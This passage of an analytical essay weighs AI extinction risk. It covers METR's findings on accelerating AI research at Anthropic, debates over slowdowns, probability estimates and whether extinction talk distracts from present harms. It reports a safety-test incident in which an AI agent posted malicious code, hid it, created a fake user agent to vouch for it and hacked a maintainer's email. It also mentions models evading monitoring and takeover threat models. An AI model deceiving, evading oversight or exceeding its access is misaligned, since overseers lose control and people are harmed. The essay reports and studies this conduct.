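| Growth in the combined score since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same measurement under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The lowest of these would mean hardly anything had changed. The 1.4 is awkward too, and METR says it may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but said this was very uncertain. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

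Some people saw the danger coming, but it was hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models rule this out. A year earlier, El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reviewed the record since 2023 and found no sustained recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly improves the AI that follows it. That was a reasonable reading of the public evidence at the time, although by METR's reckoning the faster period had begun the month before.

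Even now, outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, but it also means that the public may be less likely to see evidence of danger when that evidence is stronger. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers shouldn't assume it was conclusive.

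Anthropic's own account had been too reassuring. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one set of private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

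Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had said only the day before that its newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading, but they show how hard it can be even for the people applying a threshold to tell whether it has been crossed.

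This record partly supports both sides. Anthropic had defined a warning sign in advance, let outsiders look for it and acknowledged it within days of their report, while the risk from its existing models still seemed low. That is roughly what Richards and colleagues hoped people would do. But it depended on one company's willingness to give outsiders access, and most people learned of the speed-up a year after it began. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Models also sometimes behave badly in ways that their developers' monitoring misses.

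### Cooperation: six weeks, or two or three days

Anthropic slowed down a little after seeing the sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the extinction statement in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. But he wants the industry to go slowly enough to develop AI safely.

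Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

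The six-week delay is substantial in calendar time, and no leading company did as much after the 2023 letter. But in Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because the rest of the company's research continues.

Lifland expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has promised to try 14 days. He projects that if it kept to that throughout the period of fastest progress, AI that can do all AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, which in Lifland's model would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These are medians of very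 wide ranges, from forecasters who already expect rapid progress, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The comparison between the measures is more useful, and it favours limits on using AI for research over delays to a single training run.

They disagree more deeply about whether one country can do this alone. Amodei believes people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he wants talks with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland is right, a slowdown without China would use up that lead long before the risks became very small.

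Within the United States, cooperation so far is voluntary. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, encouraged steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the access of employees. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. That is far more than existed when the essay appeared. Auditors can help people recognize a danger, but hiring them doesn't oblige a company to stop when they find one.

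Companies that try to slow down together may also be sued. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit may fail, but the threat of one gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against joint restraint. Amodei's proposed legislation would avoid part of this problem by letting the government block a dangerous model's training or release, so rivals would not have to agree among themselves.

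## Does extinction risk deserve priority over present harms?

Delays, audits and new laws all have downsides, and governments could put the same effort into reducing harms that AI already causes. Richards and colleagues compared the argument for prioritizing extinction risk to Pascal's wager, which relies on the possibility of an infinite loss.

### Pascal's wager in finite numbers

The case for priority works without infinity. About 8 billion people are alive today, so if p is the probability that AI kills everyone,

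expected deaths = p × 8 billion

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| One in a billion | 8 |

A 10% risk of extinction would outrank almost anything else on a government's agenda, while a one-in-a-billion risk would matter less than deaths from bee stings. Even leaving out future generations, who are the usual reason for calling the loss infinite, the priority depends on how likely extinction is, and the two sides disagree about that likelihood.

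In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), Bengio cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. He wrote that probabilities like that "are not Pascal's wager territory" and that the losses don't have to be infinite to be unacceptable. This is a good answer for anyone who believes the 5% estimate, but the essay's authors don't, so for them it only raises the question of where the estimate came from.

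A high probability isn't enough to make a risk a priority, because money spent on it is only useful if it lowers that probability. Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, but it is far from certain that they could. Spending more on a 10% risk that nobody knew how to reduce would save no one, while a treaty that halved a 0.1% risk would save an expected 4 million people.

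Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, immediately complained that he had not said what anybody should do about it. Sridhar had made a similar point in 2023, contrasting AI with climate change, where everyone knows that the answer is to cut emissions.

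### How low the bar should be

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks critics of extinction warnings often forget a basic rule of safety. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) makes this argument against a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday, but the rule also applies to the Noema essay.

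Emergency departments follow this rule when they investigate many harmless chest pains to avoid missing a heart attack. NASA's managers broke it in 1986. The day before the space shuttle *Challenger* was due to launch, engineers warned them that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. The managers pressed for a launch anyway, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of disaster per flight, while NASA engineers surveyed afterwards put the risk at about one in 100.

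Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on those who want to set the danger aside. They need to be extremely confident, and they should allow for the chance that they are wrong. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI.

Price's rule is a good reason not to dismiss extinction risk, and the *Nature* editorial seems to break it. Richards and colleagues mostly don't, since they want research on extinction to continue. But the rule only covers when people may ignore a danger, and a danger can deserve attention without being a global priority. The aviation figure doesn't help much in deciding whether extinction should be one, because it is a rate per flight and it's unclear what would count as a flight for AI. It could be a year, a training run or the whole future of the technology.

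Precaution can also mean losing benefits. Richards argued that limiting industrial development too early would have forfeited much of what industrialisation brought, and that the same goes for AI. Bengio accepts that precaution has this drawback but still favours it, even if that meant finding "the cure for cancer a bit later". Such a delay is reasonable if the chance of extinction is 5%, but not if it is one in a billion.

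### Where the probabilities come from

Richards replies that experts are inventing these probabilities, like palaeontologists voting on the colour of a dinosaur. In his 2023 FAQ, Bengio had proposed polling experts from several fields and averaging their probabilities, which is close to what Richards objects to.

Averaging expert estimates can mislead. Suppose nine out of ten experts say the probability of extinction is zero and the tenth says 10%. The average is 1%, which implies 80 million expected deaths, all of them from one person's guess. The average is a useful warning if that person knows something the others don't, but otherwise it's noise.

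Price answers that people who manage risks often have to rely on rough, disputed judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The *Challenger* engineers, for example, had no large statistical trials. Bengio would trust a poll of AI researchers to some extent, much as people trust economists' long-term forecasts, but he doesn't think it should settle policy alone. He also gives weight to plain questions, such as what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence with dangerous goals.

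The dinosaur comparison leaves out the need to decide, since nobody has to act on a dinosaur's colour. But the *Challenger* comparison is too generous to AI researchers, because those engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Palaeontologists have worked out the colours of some dinosaurs by finding better evidence, in the form of pigment traces in fossil feathers. Richards also wanted better evidence for AI.

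### What would change Richards's mind

In 2023 Richards thought AI researchers were roughly where climate scientists had been in the 1970s, when the data were not yet clear. He said he would make AI safety a priority if the field came to look more like climate science around 2000. By then climate scientists had measured the warming, could largely explain it and knew what would reduce it.

Experts are much more alarmed now than they were in 2023. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings, recently joined OpenAI's board. In Toronto in November 2026, he said that if AI development continues as fast as possible, an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). His shorter-term estimate is in the title of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

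Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover that everybody survived would still count. His coin-flip estimate is therefore for takeover rather than extinction, the essay's subject. Hinton was referring to extinction when he told the BBC in September that 10% was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%.

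These numbers alone don't meet Richards's condition, because they are still guesses, even if they are more alarming. In Toronto, Hinton repeated his 2023 argument that less intelligent systems rarely control more intelligent ones. The nine people Zeteo quotes had chosen to speak out, so they aren't a fair sample, although one of them, Anna Wang of Anthropic, said the fear was common among colleagues. Still, people inside the companies have seen models and data that outsiders haven't, so their opinions may reflect evidence that nobody else can check.

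Christiano also described a real incident from a safety test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran earlier in 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts how an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When people got in its way, it tried to hide what it had done. It created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and it hacked the email of the person who maintained the code.

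This is much closer to what Richards asked for. The agent treated people as obstacles, as the power-seeking argument predicts, and METR has measured faster progress at Anthropic. But deceiving a software maintainer takes far less capability than defeating a government. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to do that will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. That is a forecast, and nobody has tested the steps that would lead from the agent's behavior to that capability.

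Sceptics doubt that those steps will follow. El Louadi argued in December 2025 that even when AI systems improve through self-play or simulated evolution, people define the goal and the range of possible changes. He saw this as ordinary optimisation rather than a machine redesigning itself. His argument still gives some reason to doubt a sudden, open-ended explosion in AI capabilities. It gives less reason to expect slow progress, because AI can accelerate research even if people choose all the goals.

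There is also no agreed remedy comparable to cutting emissions. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Amodei opposes a pause. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then left mathematics for AI safety, thinks something like an international treaty to slow development would have the largest effect, especially in the short term.

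The evidence for extinction risk from AI is now stronger than the evidence for climate change was in the 1970s, but it hasn't reached the level of 2000, which is the standard Richards set. Climate scientists had three decades to close that gap. If Christiano is even roughly right about the timing, evidence that good could arrive too late to be useful for AI, and Bengio points out that laws and treaties can take years or decades to put in place. Gowers decided not to wait and joined the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He didn't know how worried he ought to be, but he joined because the stakes were so high.

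### Do researchers act as if they believe it?

The essay inferred from researchers' behaviour that most of them don't expect a catastrophe. The events of September 2026 count against this. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) reports that Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned partly because of the danger. He said executives and senior researchers often sound calmer in the press than in private. Bilal Chughtai, who had resigned from a safety job at Google DeepMind, then gave a similar warning.

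Many others have stayed. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best but says it has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. His colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would give up his Anthropic shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the company's stock market listing brought in billions. That is a fair question, though someone might also stay because the company would carry on without them and they can do more for safety from inside.

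Gowers offers an explanation for inaction that is missing from the essay. He had avoided thinking hard about extinction because he feared it would give him moral responsibilities he didn't want, just as he had once avoided reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in case it made him a vegetarian. People can fail to act on a danger because they would rather not find out how likely it is. Researchers' inaction is therefore weak evidence of what they believe, and resignations, though sincere, don't show that the researchers who resign are right.

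### Does talk of extinction distract people?

If extinction were likely enough, addressing the risk would justify some distraction from present harms. But people can also test whether that distraction happens.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a version of the distraction claim, common in the media, that talk of extinction feeds investment in AI and lets technology executives dominate policy. They find no evidence that such talk caused the investment. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the concern about extinction. They add that many signatories of the extinction statement had no stake in the industry. This doesn't refute Richards and colleagues, whose main argument is that attention is limited, regardless of the companies' motives.

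*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test so far. In 2024, the two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with a total of 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different outcomes of AI.

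The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction claim were right, the same headlines should have made them less worried about immediate harms:

| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
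| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

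The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Only the drop in Study 2 supports the distraction claim, but it narrowly misses that threshold and didn't recur in the larger Study 3. But Study 3 had no British participants, so the headlines might have had some effect in Britain.

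These results are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people dismiss bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about attention, because someone can rate every danger nine out of ten, while a parliament has limited time to debate bills. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is a more careful claim than the paper's title makes.

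Richards told his interviewer that politicians remember only a few items from any discussion, and that if one was extinction by a rogue AI, "I guarantee you they will remember that one". It would take the place of another item they could have remembered, such as a warning about biased software in mortgage decisions. Testing this would require evidence about which bills lost time, which grants funders refused and which projects researchers dropped, and a survey of the public can't provide that.

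An AI governance researcher who was closer to the extinction camp looked for evidence of this kind in December 2023, and examined five strands:

- **Policy:** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the British government's AI summit in November, however, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk.
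- **Searches:** Google searches about existential risk had little clear effect on searches for most present harms or for the people and groups working on them. They went with fewer searches about copyright and more for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI.
- **Followers:** Well-known critics of present harms gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
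- **Funding:** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021.
- **Environmentalism:** The few environmentalists who care mainly about problems such as habitat loss do grumble that climate change takes all the attention.

The funding and the executive order are the most useful evidence because they concern institutions. They count against the strongest form of the claim, that concern about extinction displaces every other concern. But the grants came within months of the extinction statement, and funders can take longer than that to change what they fund. And no one can tell what the executive order would have contained without the warnings. The summit and the environmentalists give the essay some support.

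Britain's House of Lords also said that fears about human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

By 2025 some people who worried about extinction had concluded that it was a poor campaign message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low since 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until news reports in August 2025 linked chatbots to suicides.

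This counts against the distraction claim, since a subject that hardly anyone looks up isn't taking much attention from others. A present harm could also still get people's attention after two years of warnings about extinction. But the finding supports the essay's practical advice, because Trippenbach and colleagues want to prevent extinction and propose to do so by campaigning on everyday harms. Their tests may already be out of date, because Coxon's warning drew 24 million views in September 2026.

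Tsimerman's move took research time away from mathematics, not from the study of biased software. Gowers's case fits the essay better, since climate change had been his "anxiety of choice" until recently. But he doesn't say he now does less about it.

In American policy, attention to extinction may not have been the main obstacle to action on present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues expected the Trump administration and the technology lobby to put faster development ahead of reducing any kind of risk unless the public objected. Bengio warned in 2024 that infighting between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction makes it harder to get the government oversight both groups want.
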